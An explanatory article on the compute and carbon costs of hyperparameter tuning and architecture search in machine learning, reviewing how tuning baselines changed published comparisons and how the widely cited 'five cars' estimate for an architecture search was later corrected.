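# Green AI: the cost of hyperparameter search and the case for reporting compute alongside accuracy

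## What it takes to produce a machine-learning result

Green AI is an approach to artificial-intelligence research in which researchers report the computation behind a result and, where possible, reduce it. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues introduced the name in *Green AI* (2019) and asked researchers to publish the amount of computation they used, including for preliminary experiments, alongside the accuracy of their models. A paper may give one accuracy figure for a method even though the work involved training dozens or thousands of models, and authors often underreport the number.

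### From training run to published figure

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large neural network has billions of them, and training sets their values from examples. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) describes a typical training step. The computer loads a batch of examples and runs them through the network to get its outputs (the forward pass). It then works back through the same calculation to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the error (the backward pass). It shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with the next batch until the model is good enough or the planned number of steps has run out.

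The learning rate controls the size of that shift. Somebody has to choose it before training, along with the number of layers, the number of examples in a batch and the strength of any penalty on large parameters. Researchers call these settings hyperparameters. A trial is one training run with one choice of hyperparameters.

To choose between trials, researchers divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the parameters, the validation set to rank the trials, and the test set to compute the final figure. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, used 10,000 images for training, 2,000 for validation and 50,000 for testing in one of their handwritten-digit tasks. In the standard practice they describe, researchers report the test score of the trial with the best validation score, so the other trials do not appear in the results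 table.

Reporting only the best run is sensible because readers want to know how well a method works when it is set up properly, and an average that included runs with absurd learning rates would be of little use. But the best score depends on how many trials were run. If 5 percent of the possible settings are good and a researcher picks at random, one trial has a 5 percent chance of finding a good setting, 20 trials have a 64 percent chance, and 60 trials have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95ⁿ for n trials). Two teams can therefore report different scores for the same method only because one ran more trials.

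The winning trial's validation score also overstates the model's performance, because the researcher picked that trial for its high score. A test set corrects this only if the researcher doesn't use it to choose the trial. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) counts any data that guide the choice of hyperparameters as development data, whatever they are called, and lists repeated use of one test set among the common causes of inflated results.

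Guarding against that inflation can take a lot of computation. With little data, researchers may use nested cross-validation, in which portions of the data take turns as the test set and, within each turn, portions of the remainder take turns as the validation set. Baygin and colleagues give the number of models to train as K_o × (K_i × |Λ| + 1), where K_o is the number of outer turns, K_i the number of inner turns and |Λ| the number of hyperparameter combinations. With ten outer turns and five inner turns, searching 1,024 combinations means training 51,210 models, and searching 100 means training 5,010.

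### Grid, random and Bayesian search

The number of combinations depends on how the researcher searches. In grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination, so the counts multiply. *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (Koster and Sigrist, 2026) uses a modest grid, with three values for each of three hyperparameters and five for a fourth, and this already requires 135 trials. A fifth hyperparameter with three values would triple that to 405.

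Random search draws each combination by chance from the same ranges. Bergstra and Bengio showed why it usually does better than a grid, using an example of nine trials over two settings. Suppose the learning rate matters a great deal and a penalty term hardly matters. A three-by-three grid tries only three learning rates, each with three penalties, while nine random draws try nine different learning rates. If the good learning rates occupy a tenth of the range, at an unknown place, three evenly spaced values will include one at most about a third of the time, while nine random draws will include one 61 percent of the time.

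A researcher who knew which hyperparameter mattered could put nine values of it on a grid, but Bergstra and Bengio found that this is hard to know. On most of their data sets, only a few hyperparameters had much effect, and which ones they were changed from one data set to the next. Random search found neural networks as good as or better than those from an earlier study's grid searches, in a small fraction of the computing time. It did less well on deep belief networks, an older type of layered model, against experts who had combined grids with manual adjustment. It matched them on four of seven data sets, beat them on one and fell short on two.

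Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next trial. After a few initial trials, the computer fits a surrogate, a statistical model that is fast to evaluate and predicts the validation score of an untried combination, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. A common rule then picks the combination with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero. The computer runs that trial, updates the surrogate with the result and repeats the cycle. Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues (2011) presented two early methods of this kind in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, noting that tuning had traditionally been a job for humans.

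The importance of the search method depends on the model. Koster and Sigrist compared the main methods on 59 data sets for tree-boosting, which combines many small decision trees and is widely used for data in tables. A Bayesian method called SMAC clearly did best on average. Accurate tuning typically took more than 100 trials, and the software's default settings often gave very inaccurate models. Every hyperparameter they examined could make a material difference, so random search would not have its greatest advantage over a grid here. These results are evidence that tuning is not merely wasteful, at least for tree-boosting. The comparison itself took a lot of computation. SMAC alone required 796,500 trials (135 trials on each of five data splits, repeated with 20 random seeds on 59 data sets).

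### Neural architecture search

Researchers must also choose a network's structure before training, and neural architecture search automates that choice. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, define its basic aim as searching a set of possible designs, within a limit on time or computation, for the one that reaches the highest validation accuracy after training. They trace the idea to the late 1980s but date its popularity from one project at Google.

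In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small network, the controller, to design other networks. Their system built each network and trained it for 50 passes over CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images for testing classifiers. It then used the network's validation accuracy as a reward to adjust the controller, so that later designs tended to score higher. The system trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. Zoph and Le picked the best network, tuned it further with a small grid search, and computed its test accuracy only once. Their strongest version misclassified 3.65 percent of the test images, against 3.74 percent for the previous best model of similar design. A separate search on a language task could evaluate up to 15,000 designs.

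The image search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, according to a follow-up paper by Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017). That is 22,400 GPU-days (the paper's footnote gives the unit as GPU-hours, evidently a slip). The follow-up search took four days on 500 newer GPUs, because the goal was to find a small building block and stack copies of it. Random designs from this narrower space were only slightly worse than the controller's, so much of the gain came from people choosing a good space to search. Later methods shortened the search much further, in one case to about ten hours on a single GPU, according to the survey *AutoML* (2019).

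### Counting the operations

Unlike GPU-days, counts of arithmetic operations are easy to compare across generations of hardware. Schwartz and colleagues define the amount of work in one addition and one multiplication, then calculate the work for everything else in a model from these two. They abbreviate floating-point operations as FPO because the more common "FLOPs" has no single definition.

For the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, there is a short rule. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it from the fact that matrix multiplication makes up most of the work. For each token (a word or part of a word), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations in the forward pass. The backward pass costs about twice as much, or four more. Training therefore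 takes about six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The larger version of Apertus, an open language model from a group of Swiss public institutions, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives 6.74 × 10²⁴, which is 7 percent higher.

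The rule leaves out part of the attention mechanism, through which a transformer relates each token to the others in the text. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), ignores attention because it typically takes less than 10 percent of the total computation. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of the omitted part to the rest is the text's length in tokens divided by 12 times the network's width. For a width of 8,192 and texts of 4,096 tokens, that is 4 percent. But Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report a newer model that can take in 262,144 tokens at once. At that length, a network of the same width would use more than twice as much computation on the omitted part as on everything the rule counts. The rule is still used for ordinary lengths. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream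 Tasks?* (2026) applies it to every model in the study, but notes that the true count varies with the implementation.

When a paper gives too little detail to count training operations directly, an analyst can estimate them by multiplying the number of GPUs by their peak speed, the running time and the fraction of that speed they are assumed to reach. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, applied both methods to Zoph and Le's search for an image-recognition network. By direct count, one candidate network took about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, and all 12,800 took 1.9 × 10²¹. The estimate from GPU time, which assumed that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, was about 40 percent higher. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

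### From power to carbon

Operations do not translate directly into emissions, because chips differ in the energy they use for the same work and power grids differ in the carbon they emit. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) sets out the usual calculation:

emissions = power × hours × PUE × carbon intensity

Power times hours gives the energy the chips use. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and other overheads. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Most published estimates are reconstructed this way because exact power consumption figures are rarely available.

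The Apertus report assumes 560 watts for each of 4,096 GPUs over 90 days, which gives about 5 gigawatt-hours. The resulting emissions depend on the site. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) lists North American grids ranging from 20 grams of CO₂-equivalent per kilowatt-hour in Quebec to 736.6 in Iowa, and cites an average PUE of 1.1 for Google's data centres. With that PUE, the same training run would emit about 109 tonnes in Quebec and about 4,000 tonnes in Iowa. The actual machine runs on hydropower, which suggests emissions near the low end. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) puts GPT-3 at 1,287 megawatt-hours and 552 tonnes, or about 429 grams per kilowatt-hour. The Apertus run could therefore emit about a fifth as much carbon as GPT-3 while using almost four times as much electricity.

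An energy estimate covers only the GPU-hours included in the calculation. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues multiply about 2 million GPU-hours by 560 watts to get 1.1 gigawatt-hours. That total excludes ablations, experiments in which developers change or remove one component to see what it contributes.

### The growth of training compute

Schwartz and colleagues opened their case with a figure from OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and compute*. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, from the image classifier AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. They described this as growth over six years, though at OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months it would take a little over five. OpenAI compared the growth with Moore's Law, under which a doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period.

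Training compute has grown more slowly since that estimate, but from a far higher base. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated November 5) finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, compared with roughly tenfold a year in OpenAI's data. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has increased about 10,000-fold since 2020. Both trends measure the compute used to train individual models, so they exclude most tuning trials. Zoph and Le's search is an exception because OpenAI counted all 12,800 networks as a single result.

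## Published comparisons that changed when the baselines were tuned

Hyperparameter tuning takes up much of the computation in machine-learning research, and whether that computation is wasted depends on how it affects the conclusions. Since 2017, several groups have rerun published comparisons between a new method and an older baseline after properly tuning the baseline's hyperparameters. The new method's lead usually shrank and sometimes disappeared.

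### How unequal budgets produce a winner

If a new method and its baseline are equally good, their trials produce the same spread of scores. A team that runs 100 trials of the new method and 10 of the baseline, then compares the best of each, will still find the new method ahead 91 percent of the time (100/110), because the highest score is equally likely to come from any of the 110 trials. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 10 trials is on average 1.5 points above the mean and the best of 100 is 2.5 points above it. The team would report an average improvement of about one point even though the methods are equally good.

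This can happen without dishonesty. Researchers adjust their own method for months while they develop it, and may then copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper or run the baseline with default settings. They may also run both methods with the same hyperparameters, which looks fair but favours whichever method those settings suit. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of training algorithms for language models, lists nine groups of settings that researchers should tune before they treat the standard algorithm as a strong baseline, and recommends comparable tuning budgets for every method. A new method may also look worse than it is if researchers run it with settings chosen for the old one.

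### An older language model against newer designs

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. By 2017 newer designs had better published scores on standard tests. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the LSTM again with two of these, the recurrent highway network of 2016 and the design found by Zoph and Le's architecture search. They gave all three the same number of parameters and tuned six or seven hyperparameters with Google Vizier, a Bayesian optimisation tool. These hyperparameters included the learning rate and several rates of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorise the data.

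The search for a four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials. Melis and colleagues estimated that a grid search would have needed nearly 8,000 to come close, but they seem to have computed 6⁵ instead of 5⁶. A grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters requires 15,625 trials.

The table gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about the next word, roughly as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better.

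| Design | Earlier published result | Result after tuning (24 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| Zoph and Le's design | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Its perplexity improved by more than ten points, while the highway network's improved by only about three, probably because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. Some of the LSTM's improvement came from the care Melis and colleagues took in setting up the model, not from the search. Leaving out one kind of dropout made its perplexity about six points worse.

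Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from different random starting points to find out how much of a difference could be luck, and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was reliable. The LSTM beat Zoph and Le's design by 1.4 on the Penn Treebank and by 3.9 on Wikitext-2, a data set about twice as large. On a third data set, where the models predict characters, the LSTM and the highway network tied at the larger of two model sizes. Both did slightly worse than the best published highway network, most likely because they were trained for only about a tenth as long.

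Earlier papers had tested models on Wikitext-2 using settings tuned for the Penn Treebank. With such settings, a one-layer LSTM reached a perplexity of 76.3. Tuning the same kind of model on Wikitext-2 itself lowered the perplexity to 65.9, a far larger difference than those between most of the designs compared.

### Seven kinds of image generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. By 2017 researchers had proposed many variants, most with a new formula for scoring the two networks. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven variants on four image datasets. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each variant on each dataset, 2,800 trials in all, and then reran the best setting from each search 50 times from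 different starting points.

"Are GANs Created Equal?" compared GAN variants using the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better). It found that most variants can reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that a worse variant with a large budget can beat a better one with a small budget. It found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the non-saturating GAN, one of the earliest.

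The variants differed more in Lucic and colleagues' results than this conclusion suggests. On a collection of celebrity faces, the average distances ranged from 30.0 for the best variant to 65.6 for the worst. The Wasserstein GAN had a lower average than the non-saturating GAN on all four collections, and on two of them the gap was well beyond the variation between runs. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a best score means little without its search budget than that all the variants perform alike. Lucic and colleagues also used a single network design for nearly all the variants, and they warn that larger and more complex images might show larger differences.

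### Random search against architecture search

In architecture search, the natural baseline is to pick designs at random from the same set of possible designs. Earlier papers had included this baseline but had given it very few trials. The paper introducing the search method ENAS tried one random design, and the paper introducing another method, DARTS, tried 8 on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10.

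Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computation as DARTS. To stop weak designs early, they trained every design briefly, trained the best quarter for four times as long, and repeated the process. This let them try more than 300 designs on the Penn Treebank in two GPU-days and more than 700 on CIFAR-10 in nine GPU-days.

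In the original comparison on the Penn Treebank, random search reached a perplexity of 59.4 and DARTS reached 55.7. With the larger budget and early stopping, random search reached 56.4, which cut the gap from 3.7 points to 0.7. On CIFAR-10, the gap in error rate fell from 0.53 to 0.27 percentage points. DARTS still led on both tasks, but most of its apparent advantage on the language task came from a weak baseline. Li and Talwalkar also list a hand-designed LSTM that reached 56.3 after tuning with the same early-stopping method, matching the published figure for ENAS.

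A second version of Li and Talwalkar's random search saved time by letting all candidates share one set of parameters. It reached a perplexity of 55.5 on the Penn Treebank, the best result for architecture search on that task at the time. When they repeated the search with different random seeds, they got 56.5, which would have ranked it behind DARTS. They reported both results so that readers could see that the ranking depended on a single good run. Of the 12 recent architecture-search papers they examined, none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

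### Optimizers for large batches

An optimizer is the rule that uses the gradients from the backward pass to update the parameters. Very large batches of examples make efficient use of many chips working in parallel, but the best hyperparameters change with the batch size. The optimizers LARS and LAMB became popular because their inventors presented them as especially suited to large batches.

Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, tested whether older optimizers could match large-batch optimizers such as LARS. They compared LARS with Nesterov momentum, which dates from 1983, on a standard task, training an image classifier to 75.9 percent accuracy in 2,512 steps of 32,768 images each. LARS reached a median of 75.97 percent over 50 runs, and Nesterov momentum reached the same median after tuning. The appendix lists their searches in order, and the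 random searches alone total roughly 1,000 trials.

LARS and Nesterov momentum both start with a low learning rate that rises over the first several hundred steps, and the shape of that rise changed which one scored higher. With a linear rise, LARS reached 75.97 percent accuracy and Nesterov momentum 75.79. With a quadratic rise, Nesterov momentum reached 75.92 percent and LARS 75.69. Nado and colleagues did not claim that either optimizer was better, because that would require tuning both equally intensively.

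The paper that introduced the optimizer LAMB reported that Adam, a standard optimizer, could not match it at batch sizes beyond 16,384 when training the language model BERT. Nado and colleagues trained BERT with Adam at a batch size of 32,768 and scored 91.58 on a question-answering test, against LAMB's published 91.48. They used 30 tuning trials for each of the two training phases. Some of the improvement probably came from correcting the code rather than from tuning, because the earlier version of Adam lacked a standard correction and a bug made the learning rate drop suddenly at one point.

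### Optimizers for language models

The same question later came up for AdamW, a refinement of Adam and long the usual optimizer for training language models. Papers on newer optimizers commonly claimed that they trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Training data ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a common standard of about 20 tokens per parameter.

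The researchers tuned in three phases. In the first, they tuned every optimizer on six combinations of model size and data. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that reduced the loss (the model's prediction error) by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. In the second phase, they moved to six combinations that needed more compute and retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. In the third, they fitted a formula to the 12 sets of results and used it to predict good settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. They calculated each optimizer's speedup over AdamW by dividing the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss by the amount that optimizer had used.

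Many earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a speedup as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers. Using the same settings for every optimizer would not have solved the problem, because the best weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW.

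No other optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best were those that treat each layer's parameters as a matrix, such as Muon and SOAP, and their speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, with eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, the model trained with Muon did no better on average across ten language tests than the one trained with AdamW (66.98 against 67.15). The original SOAP paper was among the few that had tuned AdamW separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest of all the published claims to what Wen and colleagues measured.

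The decline in speedup to 1.1 times is disputed. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues used predicted settings and checked them with a full search only for AdamW. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Qiu, Chen and colleagues argue that published results probably disagree because the larger models were trained with poor settings. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a network grows. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly vanished when the rules were incorrect.

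Qiu and colleagues also explain why speedup estimates are so sensitive to tuning. Loss falls very slowly as compute increases, in some estimates in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is compute. A 2 percent difference in loss then corresponds to a difference of about 40 percent in estimated compute (0.02 ÷ 0.05), so a slightly poor learning rate can make a large speedup appear or disappear.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), which uses the same setting as the study by Wen and colleagues, again finds an advantage of about 10 percent for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. For a modified version, it finds an advantage of 20 to 30 percent, which grows as training gets longer. The figure of 1.1 is therefore best read as a result for particular optimizers and settings, not as a limit on what a better optimizer could achieve.

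Comparisons that report extensive tuning can still disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranks Mars, a variant of AdamW, above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen's team attributes most of the disagreement to batch size, because the other team did its most thorough tuning with much smaller batches.

A recent example shows that the problem persists. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) examines a change to Muon that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. When both versions used the same settings, the change appeared to reduce compute by a factor of 1.52. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each version, the factor was 1.03. The shared settings were not optimal for either version, but they were much further from the optimum for the baseline.

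A small advantage remained after tuning, and it appeared in all four repeated runs at the smallest model size. It grew by about 40 percent as the number of active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) increased eightfold. Without tuning, the advantage had seemed to shrink with model size, so the original comparison got both the amount and the trend wrong. The evidence for growth is thin, though, because Xin ran each setting only once at the two larger sizes.

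### Diminishing returns, unfair comparisons and wasted trials

Critics of heavy tuning may be claiming that more tuning brings smaller and smaller gains, that comparisons mislead when some methods are tuned more than others, or that heavy tuning never improves the conclusions of research. People often treat these as one claim, but the evidence for each is very different.

Taking the best of many trials gives diminishing returns. In the bell-curve example, going from 100 trials to 1,000 raises the expected best score from 2.5 to 3.2 points above the mean, so the last 900 trials add less than half as much as the first 10. Similarly, Melis and colleagues found that most settings in a fairly wide region around their best LSTM gave perplexities within 3.0 points of it, so a good setting was much easier to find than the best one. The returns also depend on the task. When Nado and colleagues allowed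 6,000 training steps instead of 2,512, several optimizers passed the accuracy target with little tuning.

Even small gains from tuning can affect a comparison. Three points of perplexity is more than twice the LSTM's lead over Zoph and Le's design on the Penn Treebank, so a researcher who stopped at a good but not optimal setting for one of the two could easily have reported the wrong winner.

There is good evidence from studies of language models, image generators, architecture search and optimizers that unequal tuning can make comparisons misleading. These studies don't show how often this happens, because researchers tend to recheck results they already doubt. DARTS and the matrix-based optimizers all kept some advantage over a well-tuned baseline, so the studies don't show that new methods are generally worthless either.

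The same studies show that heavy tuning can improve conclusions, although it does harm when only the new method receives it. Melis and colleagues needed a large search to show that the LSTM was not obsolete, and Nado and colleagues ran about 1,000 trials before matching LARS with an older optimizer. In both cases, the earlier errors came from tuning one side of the comparison too little, and more tuning corrected them.

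Giving every method the same small tuning budget would be fair and save compute, but Lucic and colleagues found that with a limited budget they could not establish any statistically significant difference between GANs. The size of the budget can also change which method is preferable. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image classifiers. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data. But with only one setting, picked at random from a fixed pool, the expected shortfall from the best result was 13.66 percent for Muon and 7.52 percent for AdamW. Someone who can run only one trial may therefore sensibly choose AdamW, while someone who can run many may prefer Muon.

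Most of these corrections took a lot of compute. Lucic and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiments would take 6.85 years on one NVIDIA P100 GPU. Li and Talwalkar spent several months and tens of thousands of dollars. Melis and colleagues report "a huge amount of computation" but give no total. Wen and colleagues used 128 of Google's TPU chips, roughly equivalent to 12 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Xin's 81 runs needed only one modest GPU, and each run at the smallest size took about half an hour. But results from such small models don't establish what happens in large ones, and Xin warns against extending the trend beyond the sizes tested.

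Melis and colleagues thought this trade-off between computation and reliability was central to the problem. They suggested methods with fewer hyperparameters, better search techniques, and "leagues" in which every model has the same fixed compute budget. Li and Talwalkar concluded that the field must either use much more compute to evaluate architecture search or develop benchmarks that need less. Nado and colleagues preferred a standard competition in which entrants don't fully know the test tasks in advance, because they doubted that researchers who run their own baselines would always make fair comparisons.

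## The carbon estimates of 2019 and the correction of the largest one

Researchers seldom add up the resources they use for tuning, so anyone who wants the total for developing a model usually has to reconstruct it. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) did this for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of machine learning that deals with text, in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They estimated the energy use, carbon emissions and financial cost of training several well-known models, and totalled every training run in one of their own projects. Their largest estimate was for an architecture search at Google, but it became famous as the carbon emissions from training a single model. It was also 88 times too high for the search as Google ran it.

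### From a day of measurement to a full training run

Strubell and colleagues ran each model's public code for up to a day, in most cases on a single NVIDIA Titan X GPU. They repeatedly read the power draw of the GPU and the main processor from the manufacturers' monitoring tools and averaged the readings. They took the training time and the number of GPUs from the original papers, estimated the energy used by the GPUs, main processor and memory, and converted it to carbon emissions. They used a PUE of 1.58, the 2018 average for data centres, and a carbon intensity of 0.954 pounds of CO₂-equivalent per kilowatt-hour (0.433 kilograms), the average for US electricity.

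The larger version of the original transformer trained for 84 hours on eight P100 GPUs, in a machine that drew 1,515 watts. "Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" estimated that this used 201 kilowatt-hours, including data-center overhead, and emitted 192 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent. Its estimate for training the language model BERT was 1,438 pounds, less than its figure of 1,984 pounds for one passenger flying between New York and San Francisco.

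The method assumes that a Titan X draws about as much power as the chips in the original runs, but it may draw less. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, the 2021 paper that corrected the search estimate, reports 296 watts per P100 for the same transformer, counting everything in the rack. Strubell and colleagues had used 189 watts. At 296 watts, the run takes 316 kilowatt-hours in an average US data centre. The 2019 estimates were therefore probably too low for ordinary training runs.

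### What it took to develop one model

Strubell and colleagues also went through the logs of a model they had published the year before, Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention, which analyses a sentence's grammar and identifies who did what to whom. The paper introducing it had won a best-paper award at a leading NLP conference. Over the project's 172 days, the team ran 123 small grid searches, totalling 4,789 jobs. The shortest crashed after three minutes, and the longest ran for nine days. Together the jobs used 239,942 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 27 years on one GPU, or nearly 60 GPUs running continuously for the whole project.

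Training the model once takes 120 GPU-hours and costs $52 to $175 at cloud prices. Strubell and colleagues estimated that adapting it to a new data set would take 24 runs and cost $1,238 to $4,205. The full project would have cost $103,000 to $350,000 and used about $9,870 of electricity. Emissions rise proportionally, from 39 pounds for one run to 78,468 pounds (36 tonnes) for the project. Reporting only the cost of one run would have understated the cost of the research by a factor of about 2,000.

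These are the most reliable numbers in the paper because the GPU-hours come from logs rather than other people's publications. The later correction does not affect them. Strubell and colleagues call the project representative of NLP work, but a single project can't establish a typical ratio, and a prize-winning one may have had more tuning than most.

Strubell and colleagues pointed out that if authors described their tuning time, readers could see when a new method had received more of it than its baseline, a kind of unfair comparison that later reruns exposed. They asked authors to report training time, computational resources and sensitivity to hyperparameters. All 123 searches in their own case study were grid searches. NLP researchers rarely used random or Bayesian search, so Strubell and colleagues also wanted popular software to make both easy to use.

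### The estimate for an architecture search

The famous figure concerns *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019), which used evolutionary search to look for a better design than the transformer for machine translation. The search kept a population of 100 designs, seeded with the transformer. It repeatedly took the best of a random group of 30, altered some of its features at random, trained the new design, scored it on validation data and removed a weak design to make room. To save computation, it trained each candidate briefly and gave more steps only to those that beat the population's average. The main search went through about 15,000 candidates in 979 million training steps. Without stopping weak candidates early, the same number of candidates would have needed 3.6 billion steps.

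To turn steps into hours, Strubell and colleagues used the larger transformer, which had taken 84 hours for 300,000 steps, or 0.00028 hours per step. For 979 million steps that gives 274,120 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. The rest is the same conversion as before:

1,515.43 watts × 274,120 hours ÷ 1000 = 415,410 kWh

415,410 kWh × 1.58 = 656,347 kWh

656,347 kWh × 0.954 = 626,155 pounds, or about 284 tonnes

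An average car emits 126,000 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent over its lifetime, fuel included, so the search's estimated emissions equaled those of about five cars. Strubell and colleagues compared this with a gain of only 0.1 on BLEU, the usual score for machine translation.

Strubell and colleagues also estimated the same search on TPUs, chips that Google designed for machine learning, and the result doesn't match their GPU estimate. So and colleagues had written that the smaller "base" transformer takes ten hours for 300,000 steps on one TPU v2. From this, Strubell and colleagues got about 32,600 chip-hours and a cloud price of $44,055 to $146,848, compared with $942,973 to $3.2 million for the GPU version. Some of that gap comes from the chips, but much of it comes from using the base model in the TPU calculation and the big model in the GPU one. They left the carbon column blank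 for the TPUs because there was no public information on the chip's power draw, so the only carbon figure available came from the GPU calculation, which used the wrong model.

### How five cars became the cost of one model

Strubell and colleagues were writing for specialists, who would know that an architecture search is not an ordinary training run. But their summary table made it easy to confuse the two, because it lists the 626,155 pounds under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", in a row marked "w/ neural architecture search".

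*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), whose four authors include Strubell, traces how the estimate spread. One of the 2019 authors posted a table containing it on Twitter, many people shared the table, and the press picked it up. The headline in MIT Technology Review (2019) attributed the emissions of five cars to training a single AI model. The article itself was more careful. It named architecture search as the source of the extra emissions and gave about 1,400 pounds as the highest figure for a model trained without it. The headline's claim spread further than this explanation, and MIT's *Shrinking Deep Learning's Carbon Footprint* gave 626,000 pounds as the emissions from training a large deep-learning model.

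Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, found that more than 1,000 papers cited the 2019 study for the carbon impact of machine learning, and that some had confused the search that produced the Evolved Transformer with the training of the model. Those papers reported that training took more than two million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars. Training the medium version takes 120 TPU-hours and costs $40.

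Patterson and colleagues put the emissions of that run at 2.4 kilograms, 120,000 times less than the five-car figure. This estimate accounts for the clean electricity that Google buys for its Iowa data centre. Without that deduction, the estimate is 14.3 kilograms, about 20,000 times less than the five-car figure.

The claim was still circulating in April 2025, when Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy consumption and found that 9 percent repeated that training a language model emits as much as five cars. By then the figure was too low for some of the largest models. Meta reported 8,930 tonnes for its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, more than 30 times the 284 tonnes estimated in 2019. Luccioni and colleagues warn against using the five-car figure as a stand-in for all training, but they don't mention in their history of it that the search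 itself had emitted far less than estimated.

### What the search had actually used

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* corrected the largest estimate. Seven of its nine authors worked at Google, and its appendix acknowledges that they included all three inventors of the Evolved Transformer. They knew how the search had run and could measure its power use, which nobody outside the company could do. They also had a personal and commercial interest in a lower estimate.

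The 2019 calculation overestimated the size of the job in two ways. The search trained base transformers, which take 0.00012 hours per step on the GPUs in question, not 0.00028, a difference of 2.3 times. It also used batches one eighth of the assumed size, so each candidate needed one chip instead of eight. If everything else in the calculation stays the same, these two corrections reduce the estimate by a factor of 18.7, from 284 tonnes to 15.2, which is the correcting paper's figure for an average organisation.

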